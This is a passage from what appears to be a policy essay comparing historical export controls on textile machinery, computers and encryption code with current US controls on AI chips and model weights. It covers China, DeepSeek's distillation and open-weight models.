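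| Machines | Textile machinery; computers under CoCom | Foreign mills paid 20% to 50% more; Soviet users had fewer and older computers | Controls on accelerators and EUV machines |
| Designs | IBM's proprietary information | Copies appeared about seven years late | Hidden training methods; defences against distillation |
| Code | Encryption software | Days for experts, years for ordinary users | Proposed Chinese limits on publishing weights |

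The US-Japan dispute was mainly about prices and market access, so it fits none of these rows. It is closer to US efforts to make allies adopt its chip policy. Japan gave way partly because it depended on the United States for its defence and its largest export market. The Netherlands and South Korea are in a similar position today, but China is not.

China's travel approvals have the same purpose as Britain's old laws. But Slater could build his machines from materials he found in Rhode Island, while an AI researcher needs an employer with thousands of accelerators. A Chinese researcher who joins OpenAI will have them, but one who leaves America for China may not, so emigration to China does less to close the gap. Qian's case is a warning about excluding Chinese scientists from the United States, but China had very few rocket experts in 1955 and now trains many of its own AI researchers,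 so each person it gains from America today will usually matter less than Qian did.

Chip controls should have more effect than the textile ban did. Compute is an AI laboratory's largest expense, while machinery added only a few per cent to the cost of cloth, and no mechanic can build an EUV machine from memory. The government can also get closer to Hindley's list of machines, because new software lets Nvidia check where some of its chips are. But Huawei could still grow as Belgian machine making did, since it found more customers once the controls took effect. The United States also has no organisation like CoCom for chips. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and gives no member a veto over another's exports.

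The Soviet Ryad computers are a poor guide to how far Chinese laboratories will trail. Soviet engineers had to make their computers compatible with IBM's, but DeepSeek can train a model on Claude's answers and still design that model as it likes. Chinese laboratories can also improve on the methods they borrow. In that respect they are more like the East German industries that were already close to the leader and so gained most from espionage.

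Model weights are the closest parallel to encryption code, because nobody can recall them once they are published. PGP's code was exported as a printed book, but Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would fill about 520 million pages at 3,000 characters a page. PGP also ran on an ordinary home computer, while K3 needs dozens of accelerators, so controls on chips still limit who can run it.
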